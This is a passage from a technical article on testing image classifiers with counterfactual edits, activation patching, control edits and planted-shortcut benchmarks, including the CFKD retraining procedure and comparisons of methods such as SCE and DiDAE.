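|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

All six results are significant, even the background score of 0.00006, which amounts to a total movement of about half a percentage point over 92 images. The shuffle test detects order regardless of size, and a network without randomness will often respond in an orderly way to a smooth series of images. The test also can't distinguish a gradual side effect from a gradual change in fur colour.

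The fur scores are harder to interpret because they differ by only a tenth, although the models' decisions are very different. Multiplied by 92, the scores give a total movement of 0.91 for the unbiased model and about 1.0 for the other two. The unbiased model answered "dog" throughout, so its probability of "cat" stayed below one half. That probability can't have moved 0.91 in one direction, so it must have gone up and down. The score includes all of this movement, while a flip occurs when the output crosses the threshold.

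Whether an edit flips the prediction depends on the model's starting output as well as the size of the change. A model with an output of 0.51 flips after a fall of 0.02, while one with an output of 0.99 can fall by 0.4 without flipping. Plotting the output at each step gives more information than the score, the p-value or the flip alone.

The difference between the models is also larger than it appears from this one dog. Across all the dark-furred cats in the test images, lightening the fur gave scores of 0.0015 for the unbiased model and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. The unbiased model still responded to the edit. It may use fur colour a little, or it may respond to something else that changes when fur turns black, such as the amount of visible detail.

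Penzel and Denzler found that some of the background edits changed the animal and left the background nearly unchanged, and one replaced the subject entirely. They switched to a simple program that darkens or brightens pixels towards the edges of the image. At the strongest settings, the unbiased model still called some of the dogs cats. They suspect this happened because the program also altered part of the animal.

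#### Predicting which edits change the decision

Penzel and Denzler also tested how well their score predicted whether an edit would change the model's output, compared with six standard methods that highlight important regions of an image. For the two biased models, the score was right 84% and 82% of the time, compared with at most 68% for the other methods. This comparison is partly circular, because the score is calculated from the model's outputs during the edit whose effect it is supposed to predict. The other methods' predictions were based only on the change in their highlighted regions.

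#### Skin lesions, training and rotating toys

Three further experiments used other kinds of series. In the first, Penzel and Denzler blended coloured patches of increasing opacity into photographs of melanomas. Such patches often appear beside harmless moles in a public collection. Four network types trained on images with this association scored between 0.0021 and 0.0053, while the same types trained without patches scored at most 0.0006. A ResNet-18 trained with the association changed its average answer from melanoma to harmless.

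In the second, they tracked over 100 rounds of training how classifiers that distinguish young faces from old ones responded to grey hair on one young person. The score of one network, a DenseNet-121, rose and fell sharply even in late rounds, although the network classified the original photograph correctly after every round. A result for one saved version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

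The third series needed no image editor because it used photographs of a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. CLIP matched each toy to its correct description best from the side and worst from the front or back. After a full turn the toy is back where it started, so comparing only the first and last photographs would have shown no effect.

### Units inside the network

If the feature is a unit inside the model, a changed output does not show that the model uses that unit. The edit changes the pixels, which may affect the unit and the output separately. An edit that raises the activation of a hubcap unit can change the label to "car" even if the unit has no effect on later layers.

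A network with two hidden units is enough to show this. Let x be 1 if the image contains a bar and 0 if it doesn't. Both hidden units, u and v, copy x. The output is y = v, and u has no path to the output.

| What the experimenter does | u | v | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| shows the image without a bar | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| shows the image with a bar | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| shows the image without a bar and sets u to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
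| shows the image with a bar and sets u to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The last two rows show that u is not a perfect cause, because they change u without changing the image. In the first two rows, every edit that moves u moves the output by the same amount, so u looks like a perfect cause, and no number of further image edits would show otherwise.

Even if the edit changes the unit and the unit changes the output, the edit may not change the output. Mueller compares this to a boulder rolling towards a hiker. The boulder makes him duck, and ducking saves his life, but the boulder does not save his life. Similarly, suppose a network has u = x, v = −x and y = u + v, and adding a bar raises x by 1. This raises u by 1, which on its own would raise the output y by 1, but it also lowers v by 1, so the output stays at 0.

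A combined experiment avoids this mistake. The experimenter shows the model the edited image but holds the unit at its value for the original image. If the output no longer changes in response to the edit, the response depends on the unit. If the response remains, other paths are enough to produce it, possibly including a backup.

### Replacing activations in a vision transformer

The usual way to change an activation is activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two images, copies part of the activations from the first run into the second, and computes the later layers from the changed activations. If the output moves towards the first image's output, the copied part affects the output. Testing each component takes a separate run, although *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes an approximation called attribution patching that needs less computation.

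Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, patched activations in a vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. A vision transformer has a list of activations, called a token, for each patch of the image. It also has one CLS token for the whole image, which the classifier uses to produce the answer. In their main example, one image had a square and a rectangle, and the other had only the square.

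In the last layers, a simple classifier could predict the total count from the shapes' tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens didn't change the network's answer. The tokens behaved like the unit u. Adding a rectangle to the image would have changed both the tokens and the answer, which would have made the tokens look causal.

In the middle layers, by contrast, the simple classifier recovered the count poorly from the shapes' tokens, but copying the square's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The square was identical in both images, so its token must have carried some information about the rest of the picture. Copying tokens did not always transfer the full count. When one image had four shapes and the other had one, replacing the rectangle's token gave an answer of 2. Replacing one or more of the others as well sometimes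 gave 3, but never 4.

Patching has a risk similar to that of adversarial edits, since it can put a network into a state that no image produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) gives an example with three hidden units. The first, h₁, copies the input but has no path to the output. The second, h₂, can affect the output but is 0 on all ordinary inputs. The third, h₃, copies the input and passes it on. Suppose the output is h₃ + 2h₂, and we patch from an input of 1 into a run with an input of 0, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two runs differ by (1, 0, 1), and the component of this difference along the chosen direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0). Adding it raises h₂ from 0 to 0.5 and the output from 0 to 1, the same output we would get by patching h₃. The direction appears to carry the information, but the patch changes the output only by activating h₂, which the network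 does not use on ordinary inputs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls such routes hidden pathways and notes that some departures from natural activations are harmless. Searching for the most effective direction makes harmful departures more likely. For *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), researchers planted hidden pathways in language models. In one task, when the pathways were visible in individual units, 81% to 100% of the successful interventions found by a trained search worked mainly through those pathways. To check for this, the researchers restricted later units to the range of values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared.

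A simpler check compares the effect of patching one direction with the effect of patching the whole layer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a language-model case in which patching one direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer didn't reduce it at all. The comparison is not decisive, because a direction that the original researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at that point. Other researchers also argue that effects through dormant pathways can still be meaningful.

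Penzel and Denzler prefer image edits partly because people can look at the result, whereas a single unit is hard to interpret because it often responds to several unrelated things. They also point out that a network may never have learned the feature. Two images that differ only in that feature can then have the same activations, which leaves nothing inside the network to change. An image edit is therefore better for testing a feature that people have named, but a claim about a particular unit requires patching.

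### Control edits

Any large enough edit may change a model's output, so the experimenter needs to know how edits of the same size affect the output when they don't change the feature. Suppose the fullest row and the fullest column of a ten-by-ten image each have three black pixels. Completing the row means blackening seven white pixels. One control blackens seven white pixels scattered so that they complete no row or column. Another completes the column, which is the rival feature. All three edits have the same length and darken the image equally. The table shows how the outputs of three models would change.

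| Edit | Model that detects horizontal bars | Model that measures darkness | Model that detects vertical bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| complete the row | 1 | 0.07 | 0 |
| blacken seven scattered pixels | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| complete the column | 0 | 0.07 | 1 |

Without the scattered pixels, the experimenter might mistake the middle model's response for a weak response to horizontal bars. Completing the column distinguishes the third model from one that responds to nothing. If both the row and the column had an effect, the experimenter would need an image with both bars to find out whether the effects add together.

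In a photograph, faint random noise of the same length as the edit is a poor control, because it may not affect a model that responds to any visible change. A better control uses the same editor to change an area of similar size and position. For the black dog, one could turn the fur reddish-brown, or darken an equally large part of the background by the same amount. The first control tests whether any change to the coat has an effect, and the second tests whether darkness elsewhere does. People should check that the controls did not change the feature.

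Comparing the feature edit with several control edits is also a more relevant significance test than shuffling. If the feature edit changes the output more than each of 99 control edits, the p-value is 0.01. This means the feature edit had an unusually large effect for its size, provided the controls are a fair sample of comparable edits.

Goyal and colleagues suggest checking a generator with one feature that should affect the classifier and one that shouldn't. Using coloured handwritten digits, they first changed the digit itself, which should have a large effect on a digit classifier. They measured the average change across the ten class probabilities, which can't exceed 0.2 because moving all the probability from one digit to another changes only two of the ten. The true effect was 0.152. They then gave each image a random, meaningless label and had the generator change that, which produced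 an estimated effect of 0.003. A generator that fails either check is probably giving badly wrong estimates, though passing both does not prove that its other estimates are right.

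## Tests on models whose true causes are known

Researchers can check a whole edit test in much the same way if they know what the model relies on. They usually arrange this by planting a shortcut. They train a classifier on images chosen so that an irrelevant cue agrees with the label, then see whether the edits expose the cue.

### Planting the shortcut

In October 2026, Bender and colleagues, who built DiDAE, published a comparison that used three such collections. In Square, the label is whether a small square is dark or bright, and the planted cue is the brightness of the background. In CelebA-Blond, the label is blond hair and the cue is gender. In Camelyon17, the label is whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the cue is the hospital it came from, since stain colour differs between hospitals. The cue agrees with the label in 98% of the training images in Square and CelebA-Blond,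 and in all of them in Camelyon17. The Camelyon17 training labels therefore fit "tumour" and "hospital" equally well, and only people's knowledge of the task makes "tumour" the right feature.

A classifier may still ignore a planted cue, so the test images contain every combination of label and cue equally often. A classifier that relies entirely on the cue gets 50% of them right, while one that ignores it can get them all right. Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on 800 images of squares with the same 98% correlation. It scored 97.5% on validation images that shared the correlation and 51.1% on balanced ones, so it must have relied almost entirely on the background. In an edit test, changing the background should flip this classifier's decision, while changing the square should rarely do so. Their blond-hair classifier averaged 72.7% over the four combinations, so it used hair as well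 as gender.

The researchers know only about the shortcuts they planted, and small collections can contain others by chance. In one of Delzer and Bender's tissue collections, a black bar covered part of some images, all of healthy tissue. A score that measures only a classifier's reliance on tumours and hospitals would miss its reliance on the bar.

A program that draws the images can give more detailed answers. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, drew two kinds of block animal that differ in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. When the legs were ambiguous, the animal's colour helped to identify its kind. The blocks' shape also correlated with the kind of animal, but it added no information in the ambiguous cases. They measured how much the classifier relied on an attribute by redrawing the same animal with only that attribute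 changed, which needs neither a search nor a generator.

| Attribute changed | Decisions flipped | Share of the change in score that a straight line explains |
|---|---|---|
| leg position | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| colour | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| block shape | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| background colour | 2.6% | 0.01 |

Although bending had nothing to do with the label, changing it flipped almost as many decisions as changing the block shape. But changes in bending pushed the score up or down at random, while changes in shape tended to push it in a consistent direction. An experimenter who only counted flips could easily have concluded that the classifier had learned to use both.

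### Scoring the edits

In the October 2026 comparison, each method gets two attempts at changing the classifier's decision on an image. To catch adversarial edits, Bender and colleagues train a second classifier, which starts from different weights, to copy the first. The transferable flip rate is the share of images on which an edit changes both classifiers' decisions. A related score is the share of successful flips that transfer to the copy.

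The other scores require measuring what the edit changed. A separate reader outputs two numbers for each image, one for the relevant feature and one for the planted cue. On Square, it reads both brightness values exactly. On the other datasets, it is a network trained on balanced data, with over 90% accuracy for every combination of feature and cue. The scores below use Δ, the change in these two numbers.

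- Sparsity is (√2 − |Δ|₁/|Δ|₂)/(√2 − 1), where |Δ|₁ adds up the sizes of the two changes and |Δ|₂ is their straight-line length. It is 1 if only one number changes and 0 if both change equally. If one changes half as much as the other, sparsity is already down to 0.18.
- Diversity is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the changes made by the two attempts. It is 0 if they go in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular.
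- Unbiasedness compares the edits with the classifier's actual reliance. Suppose the classifier follows the background on 90% of the images where background and square disagree. If 72% of the edits change the background at least as much as the square, the ratio is 0.8, and so is the score. Ratios above 1 count as their inverse, so overstating the background lowers the score too.

Unbiasedness comes closest to measuring whether the edits give the right answer about the model, and it requires knowing that answer. None of the scores measures distance from the original image, so the comparison doesn't test whether any method finds the closest image. Bender and colleagues leave distance out because an edit that spreads many small changes over a picture would score well on it, but people would learn nothing from it.

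### Retraining the classifier on its own edits

Another way to judge edits is to use them to repair the classifier. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for this called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD).

1. For each training image, search for an edit that changes the classifier's decision.
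2. Show the original and the edit to a teacher, who judges whether the relevant feature has really changed.
3. If it has not, add the edited image to the training data with the original label. In the later versions of the procedure, edits that did change the relevant feature are left out.
4. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

Suppose an image shows a dark square on a dark background. An edit brightens only the background, and the classifier changes its answer to "bright". The teacher sees that the square is still dark. Adding the edited image to the training data supplies one of the missing combinations, a dark square on a bright background. The teacher doesn't need to know beforehand that the background is the problem.

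Chalupka and colleagues also retrained a network on failed edits, but their aim was to make it imitate the system under test. CFKD changes the system under test itself, so an experimenter studying the original classifier has to keep a copy of it.

The teacher can be a person, but for large experiments researchers use a classifier trained on data without the shortcut. Ordinary validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, which makes it hard to choose the best retrained model with them. Bender and colleagues instead use feedback accuracy, the share of edits to validation images for which the teacher agrees that the relevant feature changed.

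Gain measures how much the retraining helped. Let A be the classifier's average accuracy over the four combinations of label and cue. Then

Gain = 100 × (A after − A before) / (1 − A before).

A Gain of 100 means no errors remain, and a negative Gain means retraining made the classifier worse. When Delzer and Bender applied CFKD to their squares classifier, its average accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5%, a Gain of 89.

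### Six methods compared

The leading competing method to DiDAE was SCE, the smooth counterfactual explorer, introduced in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025). Like ACE, SCE searches through a diffusion model, but it follows the gradient of a smoothed copy of the classifier, which is meant to keep the search from stopping at small irregularities in the original classifier's response. After every step, SCE restores the parts of the image that need not change, and stops when the original classifier's decision flips. On the second attempt, it blocks the changes it made on the first.

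In the SCE paper's own tests on Square, removing the smoothing cut the flip rate from 100% to 2%. Removing the diffusion model cut the Gain from 93.4 to 32.8, while removing the rule against repeating earlier changes cut it only to 89.9. The masks and blocks work best when features occupy separate regions of the image, as the square and its background do, and are less suitable for gender and hair.

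The comparison also included FastDiME, which is a faster version of DiME, and DAE, a diffusion autoencoder that moves every image along a single direction for a given classifier. All flips in this table are transferable, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over four runs. Gains without a standard deviation come from a single run.

| Method | Square: flips | Square: Gain | CelebA-Blond: flips | CelebA-Blond: Gain | Camelyon17: flips | Camelyon17: Gain |
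|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAE | 0% | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 54% | 5.0 ± 13.8 | 42% | 12.5 ± 22.2 |
| DiME | 8% | 69.1 ± 3.5 | 20% | 16.0 | 50% | −3.9 |
| ACE | 1% | 38.8 ± 38.8 | 25% | 7.1 | 19% | 7.4 |
| FastDiME | 7% | 66.3 ± 7.4 | 8% | 13.1 ± 3.2 | 35% | 15.3 ± 3.1 |
| SCE | 92% | 90.6 ± 1.0 | 97% | 23.4 | 43% | 22.2 |
| DiDAE | 82% | 77.0 ± 2.2 | 59% | 35.5 ± 2.3 | 58% | 35.0 ± 10.0 |

SCE was clearly best on Square. On Camelyon17, DiDAE's lead over a single run of SCE was only slightly larger than the standard deviation of DiDAE's results, so the lead may not replicate.

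DiDAE's lead on CelebA-Blond is larger relative to the variation between runs, but DiDAE had an advantage there. Its dictionary contained just two directions, which Bender and colleagues had fitted to labels for blond hair and gender. SCE had to find the shortcut through the classifier, without such labels. Labels made little difference to DiDAE on Square, where its Gain in one run was 79.2 with them and 78.2 without them, but nobody reported the same check for CelebA-Blond. The Camelyon17 comparison is fairer because DiDAE's dictionary used no labels there, but it is also noisier.

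The Gains can also differ greatly between experiments. In the 2025 SCE paper, the Gains on Square were 9.3 for DiME and −3.3 for FastDiME. A year later, they were 69.1 and 66.3. SCE's own Gain hardly changed, so its lead over DiME shrank from 84 points to 21.5.

### Why Gain counts most, and what it misses

Bender and colleagues trust Gain more than the other scores because its final step is a measurement on real, balanced images. A meaningless pattern that fools every network trained on the same photographs counts as a transferable flip. If it also fools the reader network, it can score well on sparsity, diversity and unbiasedness. On CelebA-Blond, SCE had by far the highest flip rate, but a random sample of its edits often shows masks and odd textures over the faces.

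Bender and colleagues say that misleading patterns don't affect Gain because they teach the classifier nothing. This may be a little too strong, because adversarial training also adds misleading patterns to images while keeping the original labels, and that can change what a classifier relies on. But a method can't get a high Gain just by fooling networks, since the retrained classifier has to do better on unedited photographs.

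Good edits can also score poorly on flip rate. The blond-hair classifier used both hair and gender, so when an edit cleanly changed only one, the other still favoured the original answer. Bender and colleagues found that such edits flipped the decision about half the time. An edit that changed both features would flip more decisions but reveal less about the effect of each.

A high Gain doesn't mean that an edit of any particular image is likely to be reliable. DiME made transferable flips on only 8% of the Square images and still had a Gain of 69.1, apparently because a few useful examples are enough to repair a simple classifier.

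The result also depends on the teacher and the classifier, even when the editing method stays the same. On CelebA-Blond, one run of DiDAE had a Gain of 32.7 when the teacher judged every edit separately. The Gain fell to 20.9 when people instead gave one verdict for all the edits along a direction. With a simple linear classifier on CLIP's representations, the Gain rose to 70.6.

Dividing by the remaining error makes small improvements look large when the classifier was already accurate. For example, the freight-car classifier's improvement of 0.8 percentage points counts as a Gain of 21.6.

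A more direct test checks whether a method can pick the planted feature out of a long list. Bender and colleagues tried this with images of three-digit numbers, in which 128 determined the label and 713 was the planted cue. DiDAE ranked these two first out of about 1,000 directions, and no other direction had a verified flip. For the fireboat classifier, retraining supports the ranking's choice of the water jet. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8% to 99.3% on images with one. This is the expected result if the classifier had relied on the jet, because it would have made most of its errors on images without one.

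### The reproducibility study

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways of removing a shortcut. They used the Squares, blond hair and Camelyon17 datasets, and a dataset of smiling and unsmiling faces with a watermark whose opacity was the cue. Each of the four datasets came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue agreed with the label 98% of the time in both classes. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half of one class's images and 2% of the other's. A ninth dataset showed ovarian follicles from a laboratory and had a shortcut that nobody had planted.

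Each collection except the follicles had 800 training images and 200 validation images. A rare combination appeared eight times in training and twice in validation. All the methods started from the same ResNet-18 classifiers.

- DFR (deep feature reweighting) retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination.
- Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the combinations with the largest errors.
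- P-ClArC finds the shortcut's direction in the network's activations and removes it.
- RR-ClArC uses the same kind of direction but penalises the network for responding to it.
- CFKD used edits from SCE, with a classifier trained on balanced data as the teacher.

The first four methods require labels showing which images contain the cue. The table gives the average accuracy over the four combinations before any correction, and how many percentage points each method changed it by when given the true cue labels.

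| Collection | Accuracy before | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | +1.0 | +10.2 | +27.5 | +28.5 | +43.4 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | +5.8 | +9.0 | +17.1 | +24.3 | +23.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | +6.2 | +5.0 | +14.6 | +17.4 | +28.3 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4% | −1.2 | +4.6 | +6.2 | +21.1 | +27.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7% | +0.4 | +0.3 | +1.7 | +1.8 | +6.4 |
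| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2% | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.9 | +2.4 | +11.0 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3% | +7.9 | +17.3 | +16.8 | +26.0 | +23.4 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | +6.4 | +5.6 | +6.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Follicles | 72.5% | +10.2 | +6.7 | +4.1 | +7.3 | +11.4 |

CFKD was best on six of the nine collections. Its advantage over DFR on the follicle collection is doubtful, because the test set had only about 150 images and one or two of them could account for the gap.

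In practice, people rarely have labels for a shortcut they don't yet know about. Delzer and Bender therefore also tried to find the cue with SpRAy, a tool that makes heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision and groups similar heatmaps. It worked almost perfectly on Squares, but gave usable labels for only five of the nine collections, and even then people usually had to draw the groups by hand. On the symmetric smiling faces, only six of the 30 images it assigned to one rare combination belonged there. On the blond-hair images, it tended to group people by background colour instead of gender. With SpRAy's labels for the follicles, RR-ClArC made the classifier worse than before, at 68.8%.

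CFKD failed on the asymmetric version of Camelyon17. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender looked at the edits and couldn't find the cause. Some edits changed the cells and others changed the colour of the stain, and they all looked plausible. Without a pathologist or a correct edit to compare them with, they had no obvious way to tell which were wrong. An edit test on tissue images would have the same problem even though the shortcut is known.

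The study favours CFKD in some respects. Delzer and Bender both helped write the 2025 CFKD paper, so this isn't an independent replication. The teacher had also learned from balanced images that the other methods never saw, and anyone who has such images could train on them directly. They intend the teacher as a substitute for a human expert, which is reasonable if the expert can judge the edits. DFR had to retrain on images that the classifier usually already labelled perfectly, so it had almost no errors to correct. In other studies with more data, DFR and Group DRO have done much better.

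### Whether people can find the shortcut

The follicles come from a test of whether chemicals harm the ovaries of rats' female offspring. Laboratories have to count follicles at different stages of growth, which is slow by hand. The number of layers of granulosa cells, which surround the egg, determines whether a follicle is "primordial" or "growing". Size is not a valid criterion, but 83% of the primordial follicles in the collection were small and 80% of the growing ones were large.

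*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) reports an early attempt to repair a follicle classifier using human feedback. At first, the edits that changed the classifier's decision mainly changed a follicle's size. The researchers judged 100 edits in each of three rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. Edits that turned growing follicles into primordial ones then began to remove granulosa cells. This is encouraging because the shortcut was real, but the evidence consists of example images, and the researchers who judged the edits had also designed the method.

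Sixt and colleagues ran a controlled study with 240 participants, who had to decide which attributes of the block animals mattered to the classifier. One group saw edited images in which an animal gradually changed as the classifier's score rose or fell. A second group saw concepts that a program extracted from the network, each illustrated by example images with the relevant regions highlighted. The third group saw 50 unedited images, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score.

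Participants who saw the edits did about as well overall as those who saw the sorted images, although they identified some attributes more accurately. Those who saw the concepts did worse than those who saw the sorted images. Even the sorted images were hard to use, since 50 people in an earlier study had struggled to find both biases with them.

The edits may have been less useful because of how Sixt and colleagues made them. The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn its internal representation of an image back into pixels, so they didn't need a separate generator. They moved each representation in the direction that raised the classifier's score fastest. This could change legs, colour and shape together, so participants had to work out which changes mattered. Edits to one named attribute at a time might have helped more, but the study didn't test them.

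Later comparisons of editing methods have mostly used networks instead of human participants. In the SCE paper, Bender and colleagues describe measuring Gain as a simulated human study, with a trained classifier in place of the user. That classifier only has to judge whether a square is still dark or a person still blond. Sixt's participants had to work out which attribute had influenced the decision, which is harder and closer to what an auditor does. In October 2026, Bender and colleagues still listed as future work a blinded study in which people look at unselected edits from every method.
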